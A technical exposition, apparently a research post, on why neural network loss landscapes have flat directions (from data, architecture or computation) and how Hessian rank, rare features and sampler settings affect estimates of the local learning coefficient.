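Biases change this. A unit that computes max(0, αt + β) switches on or off at t = −β/α, and units with different switching points compute linearly independent functions if the inputs cover an interval around all those points. The one-dimensional inputs then produce a curve of activations that can span all 100 dimensions, leaving none of the 1,000 weights free.

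The data cause the 980 free directions in the network without biases. If the inputs filled the space, units with different weight directions would compute independent functions, so the relations between them would disappear.

A second network can also have 980 flat directions for a different reason. Its inputs fill ten dimensions, but the weight vector of every first-layer unit is a multiple of one vector u, again without biases. Every activation is therefore a multiple of max(0, u·x) or max(0, −u·x), whatever the input x. These flat directions are computation-induced, because the network discards nine of the ten input dimensions. The matrix of average activation products has rank two in both cases, so an analysis of the activations on the training data cannot distinguish the two networks.

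### Dependent Jacobians

J(x)D can also be zero by itself. If some combination u of units in the next layer never affects the output to first order, then J(x)u = 0 on every input. Then D = uzᵀ satisfies the condition for any z. This gives one zero eigenvalue of the Hessian for each unit in the earlier layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these zero eigenvalues may not correspond to directions in which the weights can move without changing the network's outputs. Moving W along D changes the pre-activations, and J(x) need not stay zero when they change. Suppose the output is p² and the pre-activation p equals a single weight w. At w = 0 the Jacobian 2p is zero, but the behavioural loss is w⁴, so any change in w raises it. In contrast, if a ReLU unit is off on every example, a small enough change in its incoming weights leaves it off and doesn't affect the outputs on those examples.

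Dependent Jacobians can result from the architecture, the network's computation, or the data. In a linear network with two outputs, the architecture causes the dependence, because J(x) has rank at most two for every setting of the weights and every input. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero is the computation-induced case described earlier, and a unit that is off on the data but not on other inputs is the data-induced case.

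The product J(x)Da(x) can vanish even when neither the activations nor the Jacobians satisfy a linear relation. This happens for a weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer if the two units are never on together. Whenever j is on, i is off, so small changes in the weight don't affect the output. If j and i respond to features that never occur together in the data, adding one example with both features would make the weight matter. But no example could if j responds to x₁ > 0 and i to x₁ < 0, because no input turns both units on.

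A common approximation to the Hessian, which Bushnaq and colleagues use to motivate a simpler coordinate system for activations, misses this case. It omits interactions between layers and replaces the average of J_i²a_j² with the average of J_i² times the average of a_j². For the weight from j to i, the true average is zero but the product of averages is positive. On a given dataset, the approximation can undercount flat directions within a layer but cannot overcount them, because its exact zeros all come from dependent activations or dependent Jacobians, and both also give zeros of the true Hessian. It also misses flat directions that require two layers to change together.

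### Units that fire together

Some flat directions of this kind come from what Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised units, which are ReLU units in one layer that are on for exactly the same training inputs. They are all linear on those inputs, so one can mix their incoming weights with an invertible matrix C and undo the mixing with C⁻¹ in their outgoing weights. If C is close to the identity and no example sits exactly on a switching point, the units still turn on and off as before, and the network's outputs on the dataset stay the same.

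A block of s synchronised units gives s² directions, one for each entry of C, provided their pre-activations are linearly independent over the data. Of these, s are the usual rescalings of single units, and the other s² − s depend on the synchronisation.

The earlier example with inputs between 1 and 2 fits this count. Two ReLU units are on throughout that interval. If their outgoing weights are also trainable, the network has six parameters, but its output on the data is a straight line, which two numbers determine. The other four directions are flat, which matches s² = 4.

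If the pre-activations are not independent, some of the s² directions may coincide with those from dependent activations. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing s with the dimension of the space that the block's pre-activations span, but the corrected formula can undercount the flat directions. For example, a block might have two units without biases, one positive input x, positive incoming weights w₁ and w₂, and two outputs with an invertible 2 × 2 matrix of outgoing weights B. The outputs are x·B(w₁, w₂)ᵀ, so the loss depends on the six weights only through two numbers, which leaves four flat directions. The activations satisfy one linear relation, which gives two flat directions in the outgoing weights. The pre-activations span one dimension, so the corrected formula adds only one more, for a total of three. It misses one because rescaling the two units separately adds two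 directions.

Whether synchronisation comes from the data depends on the layer's depth. A first-layer unit switches on at a hyperplane in input space. For any two such units with nonzero incoming weights, some input turns on one but not the other, unless one unit's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. Mixing two first-layer units with independent pre-activations is therefore harmless only on the data.

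Deeper units receive ReLU activations, which are never negative. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) use this in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* to construct a unit that is off for every possible input, by making its bias and all its incoming weights negative. By the same reasoning, deeper units with positive incoming weights and biases are on for every input. These units are synchronised whatever the data, so the extra freedom is computation-induced.

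Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have an analogous freedom. Their attention heads copy information between positions in a text, and each head computes a pattern that determines which positions it copies from. If two heads have identical patterns on all the training data, we can mix the information they copy and undo the mixing in their output weights. The two heads might still have different patterns on other text, in which case this freedom would also be data-induced.

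### Splitting the count between data and network

All of these counts give the rank of the Hessian without computing the Hessian itself. For a network with P parameters, let R_X be the rank of the Hessian of the behavioural loss on a dataset X. R_X equals the rank of the matrix of derivatives of all outputs on X with respect to all parameters. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls this rank the batch functional dimension, and *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) interprets it as the local number of effective trainable parameters for the batch.

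Now keep the weights fixed and let R_max be the largest rank that any choice of inputs can produce. Then

P − R_X = (P − R_max) + (R_max − R_X).

The first bracket counts directions that are flat to second order on every input. In a ReLU network, these include one rescaling per hidden unit. Any beyond the generic symmetries come from the network's computation. The second bracket counts directions that are flat on X but not on a wider set of inputs.

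A network with one hidden unit, from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, illustrates the split. It computes b·max(0, ax + c) + d, so P = 4, and the dataset is the inputs 0, 1 and 2. For nonzero a and b, R_max = 3, because one of the four parameter directions only rescales the unit.

- If the unit is off on all three inputs, only d matters. R_X = 1, and two directions are flat because of the data.
- If it is on for all three, the output on the data is a straight line. R_X = 2, and one direction is flat because of the data.
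- If it is on for exactly two of them, R_X = 3 and none are.

The data are the same in all three cases, but the number of flat directions depends on where the weights put the switching point. Calling the flatness "data-induced" therefore means that changing the data would remove it, though the weights also help determine how much there is.

Training seems to increase this kind of flatness. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and found that R_X fell during training. Their estimate of R_max stayed close to the number of parameters, unlike the ranks on training and test images. So most of the flatness in those networks, beyond that from rescaling, was specific to digit images and would disappear on a broader set of inputs. Corrupted or highly random inputs could raise the rank to its maximum.

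A small dataset exaggerates the data's share of the flat directions, because the rank R_X cannot exceed the number of examples times the number of outputs. As in linear regression, the remedy is to add examples from q(x) and see whether the rank levels off.

R_max has the opposite problem. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues estimate it from random inputs and prove that the estimate reaches the true value with enough of them, but the number required depends on the least likely on/off pattern of the hidden units. If the smallest suitable dataset has N inputs and the rarest pattern has probability p, their theorem gives a useful guarantee only with at least 2N/p random inputs. For N = 1,000 and p = 0.000001, that is two billion inputs. With fewer, the estimate of R_max may be too low, which would understate the data's share.

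### From Hessian rank to the learning coefficient

The rank R of the Hessian at a minimum confines the local learning coefficient to an interval:

R/2 ≤ λ ≤ R/2 + (P − R)/4.

This is because, near any minimum of a smooth loss, there are coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of R squares plus a function g of the other P − R coordinates. Since g is never negative, it can only shrink the low-loss region, so λ is at least R/2. The expansion of g has no second-order terms, because the Hessian is zero in those coordinates, and no third-order terms, because they would make g negative on one side of the minimum. So g grows at most like a fourth power. The region where the excess loss is below ε then has a width of at least order √ε in R directions and ε^(1/4) in the others, which gives the upper bound.

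We can check this on the two-layer linear network BAx from the previous section, which has two outputs and 24 parameters. If the inputs span r dimensions, the method of Singh and colleagues gives a Hessian rank of r·rank(B) + 2·rank(A) − rank(A)·rank(B). A has rank one at all the solutions below.

| Solution | Dimensions the inputs fill | Hessian rank | Bounds on λ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B singular | 10 | 11 | 5.5 to 8.75 | 6 |
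| B singular | 3 | 4 | 2 to 7 | 2.5 |
| B invertible | 10 | 20 | 10 to 11 | 10 |
| B invertible | 3 | 6 | 3 to 7.5 | 3 |

All four exact values lie within their bounds, but the intervals are much wider when the inputs fill only three dimensions, because the upper bound adds ¼ for every zero eigenvalue, including those of the 14 parameters that the data leaves completely unconstrained. If we drop these parameters before applying the formula, the intervals for the 3-dimensional inputs shrink to 2–3.5 and 3–4.

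The same reasoning gives a sharper result for most ReLU networks. If the parameters with zero loss near w* form a smooth surface of dimension k, the loss grows at most quadratically with distance from that surface, so λ is at most (P − k)/2. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* bounds the learning coefficient of a whole model in a similar way, using smooth points of the optimal set. For a ReLU network on a finite dataset, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that at almost every setting of the weights, the nearby settings with the same outputs form a smooth surface of dimension P − R_X. The upper bound then equals the lower bound, so the LLC of the behavioural loss is exactly R_X/2.

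"Almost every" refers to weights picked at random, so trained weights may be exceptions. Suppose a linear hidden unit reads an input x₂ with weight a and passes the result to the output with weight b. If the rest of the network ignores x₂, this unit contributes abx₂ to the output. When x₂ is useless for the task, a penalty on large weights drives both a and b towards zero. At a = b = 0, the unit's activation is always zero, which makes b flat, and its Jacobian is always zero, which makes a flat. Adding the two counts would leave no effective parameters. But the loss in these two weights is proportional to a²b², which gives λ = ½, equivalent to one effective parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such directions as interacting, because moving along one makes the other no longer flat.

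Between the two bounds, λ depends on derivatives that the Hessian does not contain. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives conditions under which

λ = ½(R + (P − R)/m),

where m is the order of the first derivative of the log-likelihood that does not vanish in the remaining directions. For m = 2 this equals the upper bound, and larger values of m give smaller λ.

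One of Kurumadani's examples amounts to choosing one of two coins at random and tossing it twice. The coins land heads with probabilities ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and ½ + θ₂, and the true coins are both fair. Near θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, K is approximately θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, so R = 1 and λ = ¾. The strip K = w₁² also has two parameters and R = 1, but its λ is ½.

### Symmetry in the data

So far, flatness has come from variation that the data or the activations lack. Another argument derives it from symmetry. Suppose a model p(x|θ) of the inputs themselves matches q exactly at θ*, and suppose that q does not change when every input undergoes some transformation g, such as a rotation. Suppose also that changing the weights can imitate changing the input, so that p(gx|θ) = p(x|gθ) for a suitable action of g on the parameters. Then

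p(x|gθ*) = p(gx|θ*) = p(x|θ*).

Moving θ* to gθ* leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If g belongs to a continuous family of transformations, such as rotations by any angle, θ* seems to have a flat direction.

The equations are correct, but gθ* may be the same point as θ*. One example is a normal distribution in the plane with mean θ and variance one in every direction. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating θ the opposite way. If q is symmetric under rotation about the origin, the true mean θ* is zero, so rotation doesn't move it. The loss is ½‖θ‖², which curves upward in both directions, and λ = 1, as in any regular model with two parameters.

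If the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions, then θ* and gθ* must be equal because they give the same distribution, and the symmetry argument does not imply a flat direction. This applies to every exponential family (densities proportional to exp(θ·T(x)) for a fixed list of features T) whose features are not redundant. The argument can imply a flat direction only if parameters become redundant at the symmetric solution.

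The regression model f(x) = s₁u² + s₂v² has three parameters, s₁, s₂ and an angle φ, where u and v are the coordinates of a point x in the plane after a rotation by φ. If the target is x₁² + 2x₂², the loss curves upward in all three parameters and λ = 3/2. If the target is x₁² + x₂², the solution has s₁ = s₂ = 1, where φ has no effect, and λ = 1. The rank falls from 3 to 2, which lowers the upper bound on λ by only ¼, while λ falls by ½.

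In this model, any inputs that fill a region of the plane give λ = 1 for the second target, even if the inputs are not symmetric, because the effect depends on the target being the same in every direction. A symmetric input distribution has no such effect without a symmetric target. This is hard to see in the original argument because, in a model of the inputs, q is both the source of the data and the thing to be learned.

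The flatness in φ is computation-induced, since changing φ leaves f the same at every x, including inputs that never occur. So symmetric data can lead a network to a more degenerate solution, but that solution's flatness does not depend on inputs being absent from the data. Finite symmetries, such as reflections, give separate copies of a solution rather than a flat direction.

### What the Hessian leaves open

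In practice, the rank of a Hessian, and so the number of flat directions, depends on which small eigenvalues one treats as zero. Singh and colleagues found many tiny but nonzero eigenvalues in networks with tanh and ReLU units. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they kept only as many eigenvectors as their formula for linear networks predicts, and still reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002 per cent. The exact rank of such a network's Hessian is higher than the number of directions with noticeable curvature.

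The other difficulty would remain even with exact arithmetic. In the network with the useless input x₂, the second derivatives in a and b are zero at a = b = 0 whether x₂ varies or is zero in every example. Yet these two weights contribute ½ to λ if x₂ varies and nothing if it is always zero. Comparing R_X with R_max does not reveal the difference either, because at a = b = 0 the output's first derivatives in both weights are zero on every possible input. By that test, the flatness would count entirely as computation-induced, although in the second case the missing input has lowered λ. Detecting this requires moving both weights at once or computing fourth derivatives of the loss.

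## Rare features and low-variance inputs: directions that are nearly flat

Real inputs seldom have exactly zero variance in any direction. Sensor noise makes every pixel vary a little, and a word missing from one collection of texts usually appears in a larger one. In linear regression, an input direction with low variance still adds as much to λ as any other, but the loss may rise too little along the corresponding weight direction to distinguish it in practice from a flat one.

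### The exponent at a fixed tolerance

The learning coefficient describes the limit in which the loss tolerance ε goes to zero. To describe flatness at a tolerance one might actually use, we can take the exponent at that tolerance instead:

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε,

where V(ε) is again the volume of parameters whose excess loss is below ε. If λ(ε) = 1, for example, tightening the tolerance by 1 per cent removes about 1 per cent of the volume. As ε goes to zero, λ(ε) approaches λ.

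For K = ½(w₁² + s·w₂²), with both weights between −1 and 1 and s = 10⁻⁶, moving w₂ from zero to the edge of the square raises the loss by only s/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. When the tolerance ε is much larger than that, w₂ is effectively free, the low-loss region is a strip, and λ(ε) is close to ½. When ε is below s/2, the region is an ellipse that fits inside the square, and λ(ε) = 1. As ε rises above s/2, λ(ε) falls quickly, and at ε = s it is already π/(π + 2), or about 0.61.

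The threshold depends on how far the weights can range. If w₂ could go from −1,000 to 1,000, the loss at either end of that range would be 0.5, and λ(ε) would equal 1 at every tolerance below that (provided the range of w₁ was also wide enough). So the prior can affect λ(ε) even when it doesn't affect λ.

In linear regression, s is the average square of an input component, so it depends on both how often a feature occurs and how large it is. A feature that equals 1 or −1 in one input out of a million and 0 in the rest has s = 10⁻⁶, as does a feature that equals 0.001 or −0.001 in every input. The average loss is the same function of the weight in both cases, but an error of 1 in the weight changes the output by 1 on the rare inputs in the first case and by 0.001 on every input in the second.

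### What a sampling estimate returns

To estimate the LLC, researchers draw weights at random near w*, favouring those with low loss, and average the excess loss. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give the usual sampling density as proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

and the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

The product nβ sets how strongly the loss counts, and γ sets how strongly the samples are pulled back towards w*.

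For a quadratic loss we can work out the answer exactly. Let the excess loss be ½Σsᵢwᵢ², with the weights measured from w*. The density is then a product of independent Gaussians, in which wᵢ has variance 1/(nβsᵢ + γ). Substituting this into the estimate gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβsᵢ/(nβsᵢ + γ).

A direction with large sᵢ contributes nearly ½ to λ, which is its full share. One with sᵢ = γ/(nβ) contributes half as much, ¼, and one with much smaller sᵢ contributes almost nothing. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a direction contributes ¼ when sᵢ = 0.001. Four directions then give the following values.

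| sᵢ | nβsᵢ | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻² | 10 | 0.4545 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.0455 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2 |

If the fourth feature never occurred, λ would fall from 2 to 1.5, but the estimate would fall only from 1.0000 to 0.9995. Random variation between samples would hide that difference, since reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take about 3.7 million independent samples. A rare feature and one that never occurs therefore differ in the limit but can give nearly the same estimate.

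A perfect sampler would also return 1.0, so the gap between 1.0 and 2 is not a sampling error. Integration by parts shows that, for any non-negative excess loss, the estimate is an average of λ(ε) over all tolerances, with weights proportional to V(ε)·exp(−nβε), where V(ε) is volume measured with the Gaussian pull towards w* as the prior. Where λ(ε) is roughly constant, the weights peak near ε = λ(ε)/(nβ), about 0.001 in this example. The estimate of 1.0 is therefore reasonable for λ(ε) at tolerances around 0.001 but poor for λ.

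For rare features, the formula amounts to counting occurrences. Suppose a feature equals 1 or −1 in N of the n training examples and zero in the rest, and varies independently of the other features. Then sᵢ is about N/n in the sample, and the feature contributes

½ · βN/(βN + γ).

With β = γ = 1, a feature that occurs once contributes ¼ and one that occurs nine times contributes 0.45. The original estimator of Lau and colleagues uses β = 1/log n, so a feature must occur log n times to contribute ¼. A one-in-a-million feature needs about 17 million examples to occur that often. A feature missing from the sample contributes nothing at any β or γ.

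The case β = γ = 1 also has a Bayesian meaning. The estimator formula is then exactly the slope, against log n, of the term ½Σ log(1 + n·ŝⱼ) in the free energy of linear regression. As n grows, weaker directions begin to contribute to this term. *Learning Capacity* (2023) proposes an effective dimension for deep networks that also depends on the number of training samples, and finds that it levels off at both very small and very large sample sizes. The linear formula levels off at both ends too. It stays near zero until n approaches 1/s for the strongest direction, and stops rising once n is far above 1/s for the weakest.

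Directions can also be nearly flat because the inputs cover a narrow range. For networks with analytic activation functions, λ is the same whichever open region the inputs fill, but the estimate can be very different. Take y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², with λ = 3/2, and again let nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the estimate is 1.49. If x is spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the average square of x² is 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the estimate is 0.52. At this resolution the model appears to have one parameter, because a parabola is almost constant over such a short interval.

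### Rare patterns in text

A language model's training data contains rare patterns of many frequencies. Chen and Murfet describe these patterns with a matrix that has a column for each context x, a row for each continuation y, and entries q(y|x)·√q(x), where x and y are short sequences of tokens. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, which Chen and Murfet call the modes of the data. Each mode combines a pattern over contexts with a pattern over continuations, and its size is given by a non-negative number called the singular value.

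The simplest mode pairs a context x with a continuation y that always follows x and never follows any other context. Its singular value is √q(x), so a pair that accounts for one in 10,000 sequences has a singular value of 0.01. Modes in real text are more complicated. In the Pile, a large collection of English texts, one mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to", and another links an open bracket to the bracket that closes it.

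To remove the weak modes, Chen and Murfet keep only those whose singular values exceed a cutoff χ. The effective distribution is the conditional distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, among those that the remaining modes can express. Each context occurs as often as before, but the probabilities of what follows it are coarser. The theory assumes that every sequence has a positive probability, so it covers rare sequences but not ones that never occur.

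Their theorem compares two runs of the sampler that start at the same point and receive the same random noise. One uses gradients from the true distribution and the other uses gradients from the effective distribution. Suppose that, throughout the region the runs visit, the gradients of the two population losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. With a constant step size, and apart from terms that can be made arbitrarily small, the two LLC estimates then differ by at most

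nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

with high probability. Q bounds the size of the loss gradient, and M bounds how fast that gradient changes, which for a smooth loss means that it bounds the curvature. If A and B are small enough, the estimate describes the effective distribution about as well as the true one.

The theorem does not supply a cutoff χ at which A and B are small, and Chen and Murfet give only plausibility arguments that such cutoffs exist. For A, they argue that a network can memorise only a limited number of rare pairs, and that it may be unable to learn fine distinctions before coarse ones. They leave better bounds on both constants to future work. The proof may also need large batches of data at each step, whereas the sampler normally uses small ones, and they call this a weakness of their treatment.

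A stronger restriction is that M must be below γ/(nβ). For a quadratic loss, this puts every sᵢ below the halfway point, so each direction contributes less than ¼ to the estimate. The theorem therefore applies only where the pull towards w* outweighs the loss in every direction. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300, which requires M < 30. They found no published curvature estimates for large transformers, but they cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a small image network with 270,000 parameters. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120.

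The conclusion can hold even when this condition fails. In the four-feature example, M = 1 and γ/(nβ) = 0.001, so the theorem does not apply, yet removing the rarest feature changed the estimate by only 0.0005. That calculation assumes a quadratic loss and independent features, neither of which holds for a transformer.

The bound also suggests that raising β moves the cutoff to weaker modes, because β multiplies both terms, and A and B must shrink to keep the bound the same. Chen and Murfet conclude that β controls the resolution of the estimate, and that raising it makes the estimate include rarer patterns. Raising β has the same effect in the quadratic formula, because it lowers the halfway point γ/(nβ).

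The effective distribution may also explain why LLC estimates behave well on language models whose weights are probably not at a minimum of the population loss. Such weights could still be at a minimum for the patterns the model has learned so far. Chen and Murfet consider this more reasonable than assuming a minimum of the population loss, but do not claim to have settled the question.

### Experiments that change the input spectrum

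The quadratic formula implies that, in linear models, the curvatures of the loss shrink quickly if the eigenvalues of the input covariance do. Experiments on nonlinear networks go back at least to *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016). They trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images and computed the exact Hessian. They then kept the architecture, replaced the images with random patterns, and trained again until the gradient was close to zero. The eigenvalue histograms for the two datasets differed clearly both before and after training, but the paper compares them only visually.

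In a second experiment, the inputs came from two round Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each cluster was one class. Networks with between 18 and 434 parameters all had two large eigenvalues separate from the rest, and larger networks only added more eigenvalues near zero. The pattern was the same with squared error as with the usual classification loss. Sagun and colleagues concluded that the large eigenvalues depend on the data, while the number of eigenvalues near zero depends on the size of the network.

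That division doesn't hold cleanly for data-induced flatness. Some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are black in every training example, so the weight from each of these pixels to each hidden unit has no effect on the training loss. Adding hidden units therefore adds zero eigenvalues, but those eigenvalues would not be zero if the pixels varied. The cluster experiment has two classes, two clusters and two input dimensions, so any of the three could determine the number of large eigenvalues. Widening each cluster made the two large eigenvalues grow, but it also increased the input variance and made the classes harder to separate.

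In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) examined the whole eigenvalue spectrum of the input correlation matrix. In typical classification datasets, the eigenvalues fall sharply at first, and then many small ones spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very wide range. Yang and colleagues call such a spectrum sloppy, a term from the study of models in which many combinations of parameters barely affect the fit. They found the same shape in the spectra of the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix of trained networks, including a wide residual network trained to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

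Two of their theorems connect the inputs to the curvature. The first bounds the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues from above by a constant times the total input variance times a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights. This limits the total curvature but not how it is distributed. Two datasets with the same total variance get the same bound even if one is sloppy and the other is isotropic, meaning its inputs vary equally in all directions.

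The second theorem does limit the distribution, layer by layer. For the first layer, this follows from the curvature along a weight change D, which for squared error is the average of ‖J(x)Dx‖². If J(x) never stretches a vector by more than a factor √C, this curvature is at most C times the average of ‖Dx‖². The latter average has the same eigenvalues as the input covariance, each repeated once per hidden unit. With h hidden units, the number of first-layer directions with curvature above Cτ is therefore at most h times the number of input eigenvalues above τ. This is the near-flat counterpart of the h(d − r) free directions for inputs in a subspace. In later layers, the covariance of the activations replaces the input covariance, so the earlier weights also affect the bound.

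The bound is only an upper bound, so weak input directions guarantee weak curvature, but experiments are needed to show whether strong input directions produce strong curvature. Yang and colleagues report that networks trained on atypical datasets with non-sloppy inputs lacked the sloppy spectra, and that deep networks trained on such datasets generalised poorly. The first result supports the view that the inputs causally influence the shape of the Hessian. Yang and colleagues also hypothesise that sloppy inputs help networks generalise. Mao (2025), in *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, suggests that the sloppiness of the Fisher information matrix may come from the covariance of the data.

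Yang and colleagues count a direction as one that matters if the size of its Hessian eigenvalue is at least a chosen constant divided by 2(n − 1). This cutoff has the same form as γ/(nβ), so half their count is a version of the estimator formula with a sharp threshold instead of a gradual one. In a fully connected network with about 0.8 million parameters, they counted about 2,500 such directions, or 0.3 per cent. A trained network can therefore have noticeable curvature in very few directions without having a correspondingly small λ, because λ also depends on the tiny eigenvalues.

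### What remains when the inputs are isotropic

Networks also follow similar paths during training, which may or may not have the same cause. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations of architecture, optimiser and other settings on CIFAR-10 and saved 151,407 snapshots. They described each snapshot by its predictions on the 50,000 training images, which takes 450,000 numbers. Three dimensions preserved 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between snapshots, by a measure they call explained stress, and fifty dimensions preserved 98 per cent.

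A linear model shows that a steep input spectrum can produce low-dimensional paths but is not necessary for them. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, study gradient descent on linear regression from many random starting points. The vector of prediction errors on the training set can be split into components along the eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between inputs. Each step multiplies the component with eigenvalue kᵢ by 1 − αkᵢ, where α is the learning rate. For kᵢ = exp(−(i − 1)c) with c = 0.5 and α = 0.5, only the first 13 components shrink to less than 1/e of their initial size within 1,000 steps. The remaining components shrink progressively less, so the predictions move mostly in a few directions.

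With equal eigenvalues, every component shrinks at the same rate, and the predictions move in a straight line from their starting values to the targets. If the initial weights are much smaller than the true ones, all runs start near zero and follow almost the same line. When the true weights are ten times as large as the initial ones, the targets account for about 99 per cent of the average squared length of the initial error vector. The paths are then nearly one-dimensional, although the loss curves equally in every direction that the training inputs span. Mao and colleagues assume a decaying spectrum, but their general results are consistent with this case. They find that a larger ratio of true to initial weights lowers the dimension of the paths and weakens the influence of both c and the number of training steps.

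Low-dimensional training paths are therefore poor evidence that the loss is nearly flat. They depend on the initial weights, the targets and the length of training, whereas λ̂ depends on the loss around the final weights.

A Fisher matrix can also be sloppy when the inputs are not. Mao and colleagues point out that its eigenvalues can decay geometrically even when the input is a single number. The input variance then has only one eigenvalue, so its spectrum cannot show the decay. If a smooth function has a Taylor series that converges well beyond the range of the inputs, its higher coefficients matter less and less, as w₂ did in the parabola example. The decay depends on how the functions the model can express vary over the range of the data.

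The number of outputs also limits how many directions have curvature, even when the inputs are isotropic. Consider a linear network with 100 isotropic inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, whose output matrix has full rank. It has 5,500 parameters, but its predictions depend only on the 1,000 entries of the product of its two weight matrices. At a solution, the squared-error loss therefore curves in 1,000 directions and is flat in the other 4,500. With 20 outputs, it would curve in 2,000 directions out of 6,000. If the network is instead a softmax classifier with C classes, adding the same amount to every output doesn't change the class probabilities, so the loss curves in 100(C − 1) directions, provided every class has a positive probability.

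No change to the inputs would remove this flatness, because the remaining directions alter the hidden layer without changing the product. Weak inputs would add a separate near-flatness. If 90 of the 100 input directions became very weak, only about 100 of the 1,000 curved directions in the 10-output network would keep noticeable curvature. The other 900 would still count towards λ, but an estimate would almost entirely miss them if nβ were well below γ divided by their curvature.

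## Learning coefficients measured on a chosen set of data

The loss is an average over inputs, so changing the inputs while keeping a trained network's weights fixed gives a different loss function near those weights, and possibly a different learning coefficient. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used this to study which parts of a small language model respond to which kinds of text. One can also use it to test for data-induced degeneracy, by widening the range of inputs and checking which flat directions disappear.

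### Restricting the data and the weights

Let q′ be a distribution of inputs and targets, which may differ from the training distribution, and let L′ be the population loss on it. Choose a component C of the network, such as one attention head. Write v for its weights and u for all the others, so that w* = (u*, v*). Take a neighbourhood of v* in which L′(u*, v) is never below L′(u*, v*), and let vol(t) be the volume of the settings v there whose loss exceeds L′(u*, v*) by less than t. Wang and colleagues define

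λ(w*; C, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0.

If vol(t) is proportional to t^λ, halving t multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so the coefficient is the usual exponent λ. When C is the whole network, the coefficient is the data-restricted learning coefficient λ(w*; q′), which Wang and colleagues call data-refined. When q′ is the training distribution, only the weights are restricted.

In the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on data where x₂ is always zero, the learning coefficient λ is ½ on the training data and 1 on data where both inputs vary independently. For w₁ alone, λ is ½ on both datasets. For w₂ alone, it is 0 on the training data and ½ on the other dataset. Measuring λ for only some of the weights therefore shows where in the model the data causes flatness.

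### The estimator step by step

The estimator needs samples of v near v* that favour low loss on q′. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces them by adding noise to gradient descent. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) writes out the update. For a single component, the procedure is:

1. Start at v = v*.
2. Draw a small batch of examples from q′ and compute g, the gradient of their average loss with respect to v. The other weights stay at u*.
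3. Replace v by v − (h/2)·[nβ·g + γ(v − v*)] + √h·ξ, where h is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance one.
4. Record the loss on examples from q′ and go back to step 2.
5. After enough steps, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at v*, and multiply by nβ.

Wang and colleagues used h = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, with four chains of 200 draws each. By the quadratic formula from the previous section, a direction contributes half its full share when its curvature is γ/(nβ), or about 6.7. Along a completely flat direction, the sampled weights have a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07.

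These settings may also be too coarse for the steepest directions. On a quadratic loss, step 3 is stable only where the curvature is below about 127. Wang and colleagues report a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 5,000 during training, though the eigenvalues were usually much smaller. If the two figures refer to the same scale of loss, the sampler must at times have left the region where the loss is quadratic. *Patterning* (2026) uses similar settings, but a smaller step size, for language models, and reports that larger steps made sampling less stable in a separate bracket-balancing task.

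*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a related difficulty in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. With the usual γ, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When γ was large enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull towards w*. To address this, they confine the samples to a region where the model keeps its predictions, and compute the estimate that a purely quadratic loss would give on the same samples.

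Wang and colleagues expect their estimates to rank heads in the order of their true coefficients, but they do not claim that the values themselves are accurate. The estimator has done well in cases where the true coefficient is known. Lau and colleagues applied it to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and *From Global to Local* (2025) gives exact local coefficients for such networks at the most degenerate solutions and at more typical ones.

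The best available check for transformers is indirect. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models to a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, this number grew linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). But the weights differ between checkpoints, so the result doesn't test comparisons between datasets at fixed weights.

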